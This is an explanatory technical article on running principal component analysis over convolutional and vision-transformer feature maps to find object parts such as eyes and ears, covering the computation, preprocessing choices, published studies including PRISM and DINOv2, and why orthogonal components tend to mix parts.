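# Principal components of convolutional features as unsupervised part detectors, and how cleanly they separate parts

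## Convolutional features and how their principal components are computed

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes along which the rows of a table of measurements differ most. A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through many layers of small learned filters. Several groups have run PCA on the numbers that an intermediate layer of such a network computes for a photograph, then drawn the results over the photograph as heat maps. On a picture of a dog, one map may be bright over the ears and another over the nose. The network's training images had only a label for the whole picture, with no ears or noses marked, and PCA uses no labels.

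This makes PCA a candidate for unsupervised part detection, where a part is a nameable region of an object, such as an eye, ear, nose or leg. It needs only one pass through the network and one matrix factorisation. However, it is uncertain what each heat map represents. Each component has two ends, one where its values are high and one where they are low. A component is clean if one of its ends responds to a single concept and little else, and mixed if one of its ends responds to two or more distinct concepts. A concept is anything a person can name in the relevant image regions, whether a part, texture, colour, object or background. Whether a component is clean depends on the network, the images and several easily overlooked choices in the computation.

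### What a convolutional layer outputs

Much of the work on this subject uses VGG16, a network that Simonyan and Zisserman trained on the ImageNet competition's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through thirteen convolutional layers, followed by three further layers that compute class scores.

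A filter in a convolutional layer covers a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the previous layer. At every position it computes a weighted sum of the values there, and a function called the ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Sliding one filter over the whole image gives a grid of numbers called a channel. The early layers of VGG16 have 64 filters each and the last six have 512. The convolutions leave the size of the grid unchanged, but five pooling layers, spread through the network, each halve its width and height by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Four of them come before the last three convolutional layers and shrink the grid from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14. The last convolutional layer therefore outputs 14 × 14 × 512 numbers, about 100,000 for one photograph.

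This block is the layer's feature map for that image, though some authors use the term for the grid of a single channel. The essay *Feature Visualization* writes an entry of the block as layer[x, y, z], where x and y give the position and z gives the channel. A channel consists of all the entries with the same z. PCA works on activation vectors, each of which is the list of 512 channel values at one position in one image.

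An activation vector can serve as a description of an image patch because all its entries depend on the same window of the photograph, the receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of this window for a network without branches:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the window moves at each step. For the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the formula gives 196 pixels. (The 14 × 14 grid also has 196 positions, by coincidence.) The windows of neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart.

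A window of 196 pixels covers most of a 224-pixel image, but the pixels near its centre influence the activation vector much more than those near its edge. If they all counted equally, we could learn little about an ear from any one vector. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed this unequal influence in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. A central pixel can reach the output along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. In a stack of $n$ similar layers, the theoretical window grows in proportion to $n$, but the region that matters grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The proof covers simplified networks without the ReLU. Simulations gave a fitted exponent of 0.56, close to the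 predicted 0.5, and the effective region was also found to widen during training. An activation vector over a dog's eye thus describes mainly the eye and its surroundings, with a weaker contribution from further out and no sharp boundary.

### Why directions and not single channels

The simplest way to look for parts would be to view the 512 channels one by one. Simon and Rodner (2015) did something close to this in *Neural Activation Constellations*, treating each channel as a ready-made part detector. They kept the channels whose strongest responses had stable relative positions across images and used them to distinguish bird species and dog breeds, with very good results for a method without part annotations. But the channel they chose as an illustration has high values on the heads of both birds and dogs. In *Looking at activations*, Fleuret shows channels of ResNet152, a much deeper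 network, and comments that the bright blobs could be parts of objects, although it is hard to understand what they encode.

Individual channels can be hard to interpret because one channel may respond to several unrelated things, and because one thing may slightly activate many channels without dominating any. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares channels to the 26 letters, which are a basis for English but show less about what English can express than words do.

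A weighted combination of channels is a direction in channel space, represented by a vector $v$ of length one with 512 entries, one weight per channel. The score of an activation vector $x$ along this direction is the dot product $v \cdot x$, the sum of the channel values multiplied by their weights. A single channel is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. A basis is a set of directions that together describe the activation vectors, and the channels are one such basis, the one in which the network stores its values. The working hypothesis is that some directions correspond to concepts more closely than the channels do. Since there are infinitely many directions, a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

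Evidence that combinations of channels carry information about object parts goes back to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. They ran VGG16 on images of six kinds of vehicle, collected activation vectors from the layer after the fourth pooling, and grouped them with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres. Merging similar clusters left between 176 and 257 per vehicle class. Many clusters matched a wheel, a window or a licence plate. The researchers roughly estimated that the corresponding image patches looked closely alike for about 70% of the clusters, compared with about 30% of single filters.

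They then used each cluster as a detector, counting a hit wherever an activation vector lay close enough to the cluster's centre, and compared the hits with hand-marked parts. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks true locations above false ones. For seven marked points on cars, the best cluster for each point averaged 0.45, the best single filter 0.38, and a classifier trained on the labels 0.58. With a denser set of 35 labelled car parts, the gap between clusters and filters was wider, at 0.53 against 0.36. On bicycles, where filters already did well, clusters scored 0.83 and filters 0.75.

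The comparison is reasonably fair to single filters, since there were 512 of them to choose from and only 176 car clusters, although the clusters had the advantage of being fitted to cars. A larger reservation is that the best cluster for each part was chosen using the part labels. The results show that a good detector exists among the clusters, but not how to find it without labels. The clusters also did not match parts one to one. Most responded to between one and three parts, usually parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, and others responded to sky or railway track.

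Before clustering, Wang and colleagues divided each activation vector by its length, and they found this step crucial. They inferred that the visual information lies more in the vector's direction, meaning the proportions among its channels, than in its size.

PCA finds axes along which activation vectors spread, while k-means finds regions where they cluster. This gives PCA different strengths and weaknesses from clustering and from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), another common way to decompose the same activations.

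### The computation step by step

*Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Bakken, Kvam and colleagues, presents a version of the method that fits on a page and demonstrates it on six photographs of cats and dogs passed through VGG16. *PRISM*, by Szandała and Maciejewski (2022), uses the same core method. The sizes below are for six 224 × 224 pixel images and the last convolutional layer.

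Collecting the features means running the $n$ images through the network once and storing the chosen layer's output. Common software returns this output as an array of $n \times c \times h \times w$ numbers, with $c$ channels on a grid of height $h$ and width $w$. Here the array is 6 × 512 × 14 × 14.

The activation vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n \cdot h \cdot w$ rows and $c$ columns, here 1,176 × 512. In code, the channel axis has to move to the end before the array is flattened. Reshaping the array directly also produces a matrix of the right size without raising an error, but its rows mix values from different positions.

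To centre the data, we compute the mean $\mu$ of each column, which is one channel's average over all positions in all images, and subtract it from that column. We call the result $X_c$.

**Decompose.** Take the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix into three:

$$X_c = U S V^{T}$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which are orthogonal directions in channel space. The matrix $S$ has non-negative numbers $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $N = n \cdot h \cdot w$ rows, the variance of the data along $v_k$ is $s_k^2/(N-1)$, and $v_k$ accounts for a fraction $s_k^2 / \sum_j s_j^2$ of the total variance. The first component $v_1$ has the highest variance of any direction, and each later component has the highest variance among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

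The score of a position on component $k$ is $v_k \cdot (x - \mu)$, and $X_c V$ contains the scores for all positions. Since $V^T V$ is the identity matrix, $X_c V = U S$, so the decomposition already gives the scores.

Column $k$ of $US$ has one score for each of the 1,176 rows of $X$. To map these scores back to the images, we split the column into six pieces of 196 and reshape each piece into a 14 × 14 grid, keeping the order in which the grids were originally flattened. Each grid is one image's score map for component $k$.

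The grid can be laid over the photograph after it is interpolated to 224 × 224 pixels. Bakken and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest grid values. This makes the map smooth but adds no detail finer than the 16-pixel spacing. Three components can be shown in one picture by using their score maps as the red, green and blue values of each pixel.

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. Two positions lie on an ear, with activation vectors (5, 4) and (4, 5), and two lie on the wall behind it, with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each channel has a mean of 2.5. After centring, the first component is (0.71, 0.71), the direction in which both channels rise together, and it accounts for 94% of the variance. Both ear positions score 2.83 on it, and both wall positions score −2.83. The second component, (0.71, −0.71), accounts for the remaining 6%.

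Bakken and colleagues mistakenly give the reshaped matrix as $c \times (n \cdot h \cdot w)$, the transpose of the one above. With that orientation, each column of $US$ would have 512 entries, one per channel, so the paper's next step, folding each column into six 14 × 14 grids, would be impossible. Szandała and Maciejewski write the matrix with positions as rows, the only orientation that agrees with the remaining steps. They write only "mean" for the quantity to subtract, but it has to be the mean of each channel. Subtracting one overall mean would leave the differences in level between channels in the data, and the leading component would then largely reflect which channels are high on average.

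The number of images limits the number of components. Centred rows sum to zero, so $N$ rows can vary in at most $N - 1$ independent directions.

| | Six images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature maps | 6 × 512 × 14 × 14 | 1 × 512 × 14 × 14 |
| Matrix $X$ | 1,176 × 512 | 196 × 512 |
| Components with non-zero variance, at most | 512 | 195 |
| Values in one score map | 196 per image | 196 |

The activation vectors from a single photograph do not vary along at least 317 of the 512 dimensions of channel space, so PCA gives no information about those dimensions. Components computed from a larger set of images can also be reused. Subtracting the stored $\mu$ from a new image's activation vectors and multiplying by the stored $V$ gives its score maps on the same axes as before.

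The coloured pictures in the literature often involve more processing than these steps. Bakken and colleagues also add up all the channels of each earlier layer, enlarge and sum the results, and multiply the score maps by this total. This pulls scores towards zero wherever the earlier layers respond weakly, and in their example it suppresses much of the background visible in the plain score maps. Colour values start at zero, so negative scores have to be shifted up, and a score of zero usually becomes a middling shade. If the software stretches each component to the full colour range separately, a third component with very little variance will look as vivid as the first.

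### Choices that change the result

The choice of layer determines the size of part that can appear. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on cars, the best cluster for wheels scored 0.92 after the fourth pooling layer and 0.83 after the fifth, while the best cluster for the much larger windscreen scored 0.51 and 0.61. The fifth pooling layer also leaves only 49 positions per image from which to draw a map.

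Activations can be taken before or after the ReLU. Those taken before it include negative values, so two positions with −1 and −8 in some channel are quite different in PCA, although the next layer receives zero from both. Those taken after it are what the rest of the network uses, which is a good argument for choosing them, but they contain many exact zeros, and straight axes describe such data rather poorly. Bakken and colleagues use the map that enters the last pooling layer of VGG16, after the ReLU has been applied. Neither they nor Szandała and Maciejewski report a comparison of the two options.

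The components contain negative weights even when every activation is zero or above. Two directions without negative weights can be orthogonal only if they share no channels, so PCA's requirement that components be orthogonal practically forces them to mix positive and negative weights. A high score then means that some channels are above their average and others are below it, and a low score means the reverse. A component is called a contrast when each end responds to one concept, such as fur at one end and grass at the other.

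If activations taken after the ReLU are not centred, the matrix $X^T X$ has no negative entries, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem its leading eigenvector can be written without negative weights. The first map then shows overall activity and is bright wherever the layer responds strongly to anything. Subtracting each image's own mean, instead of the mean of the whole set, removes average differences between the images and leaves only the variation within them.

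Scaling matters because PCA ranks directions by variance. A channel with a standard deviation of 10 has a hundred times the variance of one with a standard deviation of 1, so the leading components will lean towards it. Dividing every channel by its standard deviation gives all channels equal weight, including those that rarely respond and whose few non-zero values may be noise. Whitening goes further and makes the variance the same in every direction, so PCA can no longer rank directions. The activation atlas essay reports that whitening helped its visualisations, for reasons not fully understood.

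Dividing each activation vector by its length, which Wang and colleagues found crucial for clusters, rescales rows instead of columns. In the four-position example, this shrinks the ear vectors to (0.78, 0.62) and (0.62, 0.78), leaves the wall vectors unchanged, and reverses the order of the components. The first component now separates the two wall positions, and the direction that separates ear from wall becomes the second, with 7% of the variance. Real layers have hundreds of channels and may not behave this way, but the method does not rule it out. The result for clusters is not evidence that dividing by length improves principal components.

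The choice of positions to include in the matrix also matters. Using all of them is natural for a handful of images, but the rows are then far from independent, because the windows of two neighbouring positions share 180 of their 196 pixel columns. Large objects and wide backgrounds also supply more rows than small parts do. The activation atlas essay took one random position from each of a million images and avoided the edges of the grid, where the network fills in the missing surroundings with artificial values. In VGG16, by the formulas of Araujo and colleagues, only the four central positions of the 14 × 14 grid have windows that lie wholly inside the photograph, although the outer pixels of a window have little influence. One position per image is too few for small sets, since six images would give six rows and at most five components. With many images it works well, and the resulting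 directions can still be used to score every position of any picture.

The sign of a component is arbitrary. Negating both $v_k$ and the matching column of $U$ leaves the product $U S V^T$ unchanged, so both versions are correct and the software may return either. In the small example, (−0.71, −0.71) is as valid a first component as (0.71, 0.71), but it gives the wall positive scores and the ear negative ones. A part can therefore appear at the dark end of a heat map, where a viewer looking only for bright regions will miss it. A region that is red in one run may also not be red in the next, even if the network and images are the same. A fixed rule, such as flipping each component so that its largest weight is positive, makes runs on the same data comparable. The positive end is still not necessarily the meaningful one, so anyone naming a component has to look at the image regions at both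 ends.

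## When eyes, ears and legs appear in the components

The content of a component depends on the images that went into the matrix. Bakken and colleagues ran Principal Feature Visualisation on VGG16 with several batches of photographs, each time displaying the first three components as red, green and blue. Two of the batches came from PASCAL VOC 2012, a public collection of photographs with 20 labelled object classes.

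| Images in the batch | What the colours separated |
|---|---|
| Six photographs of dogs and cats | Dogs, cats and background |
| One photograph of an animal | Features such as ears and nose |
| One photograph with two objects in it | Features within the objects, with some contrast between the two |
| One photograph from each of the 20 VOC classes | Animals from vehicles and bicycles, with only weak responses to the chair, sofa and potted plant |
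| Four photographs each of dogs, cats, cows, horses and sheep | Cats and dogs from the other three species, which looked alike |

Ears and noses appear only when the batch is a single photograph. The animals-only batch, which is much narrower than the batch of 20 classes, gives a finer split but still separates species rather than body parts. Bakken and colleagues based these findings on the colours they saw in a few example images and did not compare them with annotated parts.

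### Why parts surface in narrow batches

The variance in a batch has several sources. Suppose we sort the activation vectors into groups, such as dog, cat and background. Group $g$ contains a share $p_g$ of the vectors and has mean $\mu_g$ and covariance matrix $C_g$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the whole batch, which is

$$C = \sum_g p_g C_g + \sum_g p_g(\mu_g - \mu)(\mu_g - \mu)^T$$

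The first sum is the variation within the groups, including the difference between a dog's ear and its nose, and the second is the variation between the groups. If the second sum is much larger, the leading components will follow the differences between the group means. Three means span at most two dimensions, so dogs, cats and background can take up two components and leave the third for finer differences. Twenty classes and a background can take up twenty components, but a three-colour picture shows only the first three.

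For example, suppose dogs score 3 and cats −3 along one direction, while ears score 1 and noses −1 along a perpendicular direction. With equal numbers of each, the variance is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second. If we remove the cats, the variance along the first direction falls to zero and the ear–nose direction becomes the leading component, even though the network's vectors for the dogs are unchanged. A part that is missing from a three-colour picture may therefore have its own lower-ranked component.

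Small parts are at a further disadvantage because they add little to the variance. A region that covers a share $p$ of the positions, and whose mean lies a distance $d$ from the mean of the rest, adds $p(1-p)d^2$. To add as much as an object that fills half the image, an ear that covers 3 of the 196 positions in a VGG16 score map has to lie about four times as far from the rest. This helps explain why the first component so often separates object from background, even in a single photograph. Seeing parts often requires removing the background as well as the other classes.

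### What the weighting hides

Bakken and colleagues deal with the background after the decomposition, by weighting the result with activations from earlier layers. They take these activations just before each of the first four pooling layers, where the grids are between 224 and 28 positions wide. The final picture therefore contains much finer detail than the 14 × 14 score map. That detail is the same for all three components, so a crisp outline around an ear does not show that a component has located the ear precisely.

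The weighting also affects how clean a component looks. If the earlier layers respond weakly to grass, a component that contrasts fur with grass appears to show only fur. Bakken and colleagues want this effect because they aim to give a readable picture of the strongest features. The unweighted score maps are better evidence of whether a component is clean or mixed, and the paper's figure for the six dog and cat images shows both the weighted and unweighted maps.

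Their debugging example depends on which images they batch together. They ran VGG16 on new photographs of English springer spaniels and found that every misclassified one showed a dog in water. To find out whether the water, hidden body parts or something else caused the errors, they compared each misclassified photograph with six correctly classified ones, three of springer spaniels and three of the class VGG16 had wrongly predicted.

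VGG16 labelled one spaniel a goose with 86% confidence. In the maps, its head was the same red as the springers in that batch, but its body had no red and was strongly green, like the geese. Another spaniel, which VGG16 misclassified as a Sussex spaniel, lacked the green that marked the white fur on the front of a springer. Bakken and colleagues concluded that the errors most likely occurred because body parts were hidden under the water. The maps fit this explanation, but they don't rule out the water itself as a cause, since geese are often photographed on water too. Photos of spaniels with the same parts hidden behind something dry would have been a better test.

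The paper's only numerical check concerns classes. From the colours of the VOC batches, Bakken and colleagues predicted little confusion between cats and dogs, more among cows, horses and sheep, and poor results for chairs, dining tables and sofas. They then retrained the final layer of VGG16 on the VOC classes and counted its errors. The network did worst on tables, at 54% correct, followed by chairs and sofas at 73%. It also often confused cows and sheep, at rates of 6.9% in one direction and 11% in the other.

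Other numbers fit the prediction less well. The network confused horses with sheep in only 1.5% to 2.3% of cases, less often than it confused cats with dogs (2.6% to 5.5%). Potted plants had weak responses in the picture, yet reached 82%, the same as horses. The colours were a rough guide to which classes the network would confuse, but this check does not test whether a component matches an ear.

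### Cropping down to the eyes

Szandała and Maciejewski applied their version of the method, PRISM, to the same layer of VGG16 to find out how the network distinguishes a coyote from a timber wolf. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions supporting a chosen class, had not shown the difference because it marked the head and body of both animals.

In the PRISM pictures of whole animals, the paws, tails and backs had similar colours and the heads differed. Szandała and Maciejewski cropped the photographs to the heads and ran the method again, and the differences were then around the eyes and ears. When they cropped to the tops of the heads, the ears looked alike and the eyes did not, so they finally cropped to the eyes alone. Each crop removes some of the larger differences from the batch, so smaller ones can appear in the first three components. It also enlarges the parts that remain, so an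 eye fills more positions of the grid.

This is a useful way to search, but a person chose where to crop each time, and almost any pair of crops will show some difference. Szandała and Maciejewski therefore pasted the coyote's eyes onto the wolf and the wolf's onto the coyote. The network still ranked the original species first in each picture, but with much less confidence, and it ranked the other species second. This measured change in the network's output supports their conclusion about the eyes, but it comes from one pair of animals, with no control such as exchanging the ears or pasting in the eyes of another wolf. Rough pasting alone could explain some of the lost confidence, though it less easily explains why the other species came second.

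They also point out that a bright region in a score map shows only that the layer's activations differ there, not that the region influenced the classification. This limit applies to every method in this section. In a photograph of a dog beside a mushroom, for example, PRISM coloured both, although the network proposed only canine classes.

### Concepts across a thousand classes

The studies so far used a handful of images at a time. Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used 1% of the ImageNet training images, covering all 1,000 classes, in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*. Their main network was Inception V3, which is also convolutional, and they took activations from Mixed_7b, a layer near its end. A longer paper, *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues, 2023), extends the method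 and its tests.

They average each channel over all positions before the decomposition, so each image contributes one vector instead of one per position. Their formulas include no centring step, so the method is strictly a singular value decomposition of the raw averages, not PCA. The resulting directions describe how whole images differ, so a part can shape them only if some images contain more of it than others. The directions can still be turned into score maps by using them to weight the channels of the unaveraged feature map.

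Graziani and colleagues then rank the directions by relevance to a class instead of by variance. They multiply each image's coefficient along a direction by the derivative of the class score along that direction. They average this product over the images of the class and measure how far the average stands out from the value for all other classes. The direction that stands out most becomes the candidate concept for the class. This step uses class labels, so only the decomposition is unsupervised.

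For zebras, the selected direction responded to the striped coat, for lionfish to the fins, and for bubbles to glossy reflections. For police vans, it was a mixed component that responded to tyres and painted graphics but also to the chests and paws of dogs. Another direction responded to babies, teddy bears and necklaces. In the longer paper, the researchers handle such cases by clustering the images with the highest coefficients and using the mean of each cluster as a new concept vector. Unlike the original components, these vectors are not orthogonal. Pictures from ResNet50, another convolutional network, showed similar stripes, fins, tyres and logos.

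Narrowing the set of classes changed the results here too. With ten dog breeds, the score maps shown for three of them were high around the head, and the beagle's was also high on the tail and paws. When the researchers compared only rugby balls with footballs, the leading directions responded to the ball's shape and surface pattern, and a later one to the players' jerseys and socks. This agrees with Bakken and colleagues' findings, but the evidence is less direct. Graziani and colleagues select directions by their relevance to a class, so the focus on heads may come from that selection rather than from the decomposition.

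This evaluation, unlike those of the two earlier methods, used outside judges. Thirty participants answered ten questions, each showing four image regions from one concept and one from another, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. All of them gave the concepts suitable names, and agreement with other people's names was above 91% for every question. The test shows that the regions for a concept look alike. It is weaker evidence that the concepts correspond to parts, because each of the ten concepts belonged to a different class, so participants could often have found the odd one out by recognising a different kind of object.

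The researchers set to zero the weights linked to the first five concept directions, which lowered accuracy on 1,000 validation images from 0.762 to 0.676. Zeroing random weights lowered it only to 0.734. They also counted how many clusters the top images for each direction formed. Most singular vectors had one cluster, while many individual channels had two or more, which suggests that the decomposition gives cleaner directions than the channels do. However, the count depends on a distance threshold, and the clustering groups whole images, so a direction that responds to both the eyes and the noses of dogs could easily produce just one cluster.

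### The choice of layer

All three groups worked mainly near the end of the network. Graziani and colleagues chose Mixed_7b because they expected complex concepts there. Szandała and Maciejewski prefer the final convolutional layer but think other layers could also be used. None of the groups compares the components of one batch across several layers.

The best evidence on layers is therefore indirect. Wang and colleagues found a link between layer and part size for their clusters, and it should hold for principal components too. PCA may add another effect, because the last layers prepare the activations for classification, so differences between classes probably account for a larger share of the variance there. If so, parts would be easier to find in the leading components of a somewhat earlier layer, at least for batches that contain several classes. This is a plausible inference from the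 formula above, but none of these studies reports it.

### The coloured pictures of DINO features

The most familiar PCA pictures of object parts come from DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, self-supervised models that learned from images without labels. These pictures use vision transformers, not convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, computes a vector for each patch, and repeatedly exchanges information among all the patches. Its output is still a grid of vectors, so the same PCA applies.

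In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) ran PCA twice. They first kept only the patches with a positive score on the first component, which separated the main object from the background quite accurately. They ran a second PCA on the remaining patches of three images from the same category and showed its first three components as colours. Corresponding parts of the objects received the same colour, even when the pose or style changed.

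This recipe follows closely from how PCA ranks differences. The threshold removes the difference between object and background, and using a single category removes most of the difference between classes, so most of the remaining variation is within the object. The model was not trained to identify parts. Oquab and colleagues show the match visually but give no score for it.

Cutting out the object also requires knowing which end of the first component it is on. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) determines this from the network's attention map, which shows which patches the network weights most heavily. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) sets the threshold at the median score instead of zero, which keeps about half of the patches regardless of object size. A second PCA on those patches then gives a more consistent mask.

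Image content also affects the PCA of transformer features. *DINO-Tok* (2025) compared crops of one photograph that included a ruler. In the PCA of DINO features, channel 755 ranked first for the crops that kept the ruler and enough of its surroundings. Channel 616 ranked first for a crop around an eye, and channel 219 for a crop of a finger.

*DINOv3* (2025) shows three components as red, green and blue in its pictures. Eight combinations of signs and six color assignments give 48 ways to color a picture. The researchers tried them all and printed the one they found most visually compelling. This does not change the scores, but it makes the pictures weaker evidence for comparing networks. Another figure, on how stable the features are when the image size changes, uses components 5 to 7 instead of the first three.

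The same paper reports many measurements of the patch vectors, but none of their principal components. For example, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the patch vectors to label every region of the images in ADE20k, a scene dataset. They scored it by mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. The classifier scored 55.9 with DINOv3's vectors and 49.5 with DINOv2's. It was trained with labels and could use every entry of the vectors, so a good score does not imply that any single component isolates a part.

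Transformer heat maps may also be unreliable guides to location. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, another way of finding directions, to DINOv2. Some of the directions respond everywhere except on a given object, but only when the object is in the image, so information about the object must have reached the other patches. In a convolutional layer, the receptive field limits how far such information can spread.

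In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), Lin, Qin and colleagues fed the models white noise, which has no spatial structure. The leading directions still formed smooth patterns across the image, faintly in DINO and strongly in DINOv2 and DINOv3. On natural photographs, 8% of the directions in a mid-sized DINOv2 model carried these patterns, and they held 53% of the variance. In the corresponding DINOv3 model, 2% of the directions held 65%. Some of what a leading component shows may therefore be a pattern that the network adds to any input. Such a pattern cannot fully explain the part colours, because it would not follow a leg from one pose to another.

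The layer matters too. Lin and colleagues found the patterns in the middle blocks of every model they traced, but in DINO the patterns had largely faded by the last block. Lin and colleagues and the DINOv3 researchers both tested how well the features locate objects without labels, using a method that groups similar patches. Lin and colleagues used the final layer's keys, the vectors that attention computes for comparing patches, and found that DINOv3 did far worse than the original DINO. The DINOv3 researchers used the layer's outputs, with a similarity threshold tuned for each network, and found that DINOv3 did better than both of its predecessors. The model sizes also differed, so the choice of vectors may not account for the whole reversal.

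DINOv3 includes ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, trained to reproduce the features of its largest transformer. On ADE20k segmentation, the smallest of these scored 42.7, compared with 24.8 for a ConvNeXt of the same size trained on image labels, and the largest scored 47.8, compared with 33.3. A small DINOv3 transformer with fewer parameters than the smallest ConvNeXt scored 47.0. Self-supervised features can therefore be transferred to a convolutional network with much of their spatial information intact. The comparison covers only segmentation and depth estimation, so it doesn't show whether PCA on a ConvNeXt would colour the parts of an animal as neatly as it does on a transformer.

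## Why one component can mix several parts

Even in a narrow batch, PCA may not give each part its own component. Components must be orthogonal, but the directions in which a network encodes parts need not be. Ranking by variance favours large or strongly activated regions, whether or not they match named parts. The positive and negative ends of a component can respond to different things. A layer with $c$ channels has at most $c$ components, but it may encode more than $c$ concepts. A small invented example shows that mixing can occur even when every channel is a perfect part detector.

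### Two perfect channels

Suppose a layer has two channels. The first is 4 on eyes and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 4 on ears and 0 elsewhere. Eyes cover 10% of the positions, ears another 10%, and background the remaining 80%.

Both channels have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1 × 4² − 0.4² = 1.44. No position contains both an eye and an ear, so the product of the two channels is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16. The covariance matrix is therefore

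$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & -0.16 \\ -0.16 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its first eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 1.60, and its second is (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 1.28.

| | Share of positions | Activation vector | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 10% | (4, 0) | 2.83 | 2.26 |
| Ear | 10% | (0, 4) | −2.83 | 2.26 |
| Background | 80% | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.57 |

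The first component is the contrast eye minus ear. The second is eye plus ear, and its high end responds equally to both parts. Neither component corresponds to a single part, although each of the original channels did. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses a similar pair to explain the term "feature". "Cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features.

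PCA picks the mixture because it has more variance than the eye channel alone. A direction with weights $(\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$ on the eye and ear channels has variance $1.44 + 0.16\sin 2\theta$. This is 1.44 for the eye channel alone ($\theta = 0$) and 1.60 for eye minus ear ($\theta = 45°$). The extra 0.16 comes entirely from the negative covariance between the channels, which exists only because eyes and ears occupy different positions.

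The covariance matrix also leaves out the fact that the points form three tight clusters. A smooth cloud with the same covariance matrix would have the same components. Shlens (2014) explains in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* that PCA removes only second-order dependencies, meaning correlations between pairs of variables. That is enough for Gaussian data, which have no other dependencies, but activations that are zero at most positions and large at a few are far from Gaussian.

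### What a high variance rewards

If eyes instead cover 5% of the positions and ears 15%, with the same activation vectors as before, the two variances become 2.05 and 0.75. The first direction is about (−0.09, 1.00), which is almost exactly the ear channel. Ears score 3.40 on it, eyes −0.95 and background −0.58. The second component is almost purely an eye detector. Eyes score 3.73 on it, and ears and background score within 0.3 of zero.

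The network is the same in both cases, so a change in the relative sizes of the parts is enough to make the components cleaner. If eyes cover a share $p$ of the positions and ears a share $q$, the angle $\theta$ between each component and the nearest channel satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2pq}{|p-q|\,(1-p-q)}$$

When eyes and ears cover equal shares, the angle is 45°, the worst possible mixture. It falls to 26° when eyes cover 9% and ears 11%, to 15° at 8% and 12%, and to 5° at 5% and 15%. A difference in strength also reduces the angle. If both parts cover 10% but ears activate their channel at 6 instead of 4, the angle is about 7°. PCA therefore separates a dominant part from a minor one more easily than it separates two parts of similar size and strength.

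A region can have high variance without having a name. PCA assumes that large variances reflect important structure, an assumption Shlens calls strong and sometimes incorrect. A lawn can outrank a dog's eye simply because it covers more of the photograph, and a lighting gradient or an unnameable combination of textures could rank just as high.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) raises the related objection that PCA may miss a dog's head if every image of a dog contains one, because the head then adds no variation between images. This is a serious problem for methods that average each image into one vector, as Graziani and colleagues do. It is less serious when each position has its own vector, because the head still differs from the rest of the image.

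For any number $k$, the first $k$ principal components reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error that any $k$ directions can achieve. But this error depends only on the space the directions span together, so rotating the axes within that space doesn't change it. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the individual axes are meaningful. In the example, the two channels and the two components both reconstruct every activation vector perfectly.

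### Parts that are not at right angles

The eye and ear vectors in the example are orthogonal because they share no channels. Real parts probably share many channels, since a layer may have channels that respond to fur, or to animals in general. If the shares are again equal at 10% and we add a third channel that has the value 4 on both parts, the activation vectors become (4, 0, 4) for eyes and (0, 4, 4) for ears, which are 60° apart.

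The first component is now (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), with a variance of 3.84, and it separates the object from the background. The second is eye minus ear, with a variance of 1.60, as before. The first two channels are still perfect detectors of eyes and ears, but PCA returns neither channel as a component. The first component resembles the split between object and background that Oquab and colleagues removed before their second PCA.

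Two vectors 60° apart cannot both be principal components, whatever their variances. Shlens compares PCA to exploring a town by driving down its longest road and then turning only onto roads perpendicular to those already taken, which works badly if the town's roads don't meet at right angles. PCA requires right angles mainly for convenience, because they allow standard linear algebra to solve the problem.

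*Estimating Sparse Sources from Data Mixtures using Maxima in Phase Space Plots*, a 2022 signal processing paper, describes a test on a mixture of two correlated sparse signals, meaning signals that are inactive most of the time. In that test, each signal estimated by PCA contained a contribution from the other. Such signals are a fair model of parts that are absent from most positions and tend to appear on the same animals.

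Fel and colleagues suspect that orthogonality is particularly unsuitable for deep layers when all the images belong to one class, because networks tend to cluster a class's vectors in those layers. They think the constraint may be useful when studying all classes at once. If they are right, the narrow batches that reveal parts may also make them harder to separate with orthogonal components, because the parts' directions may overlap strongly.

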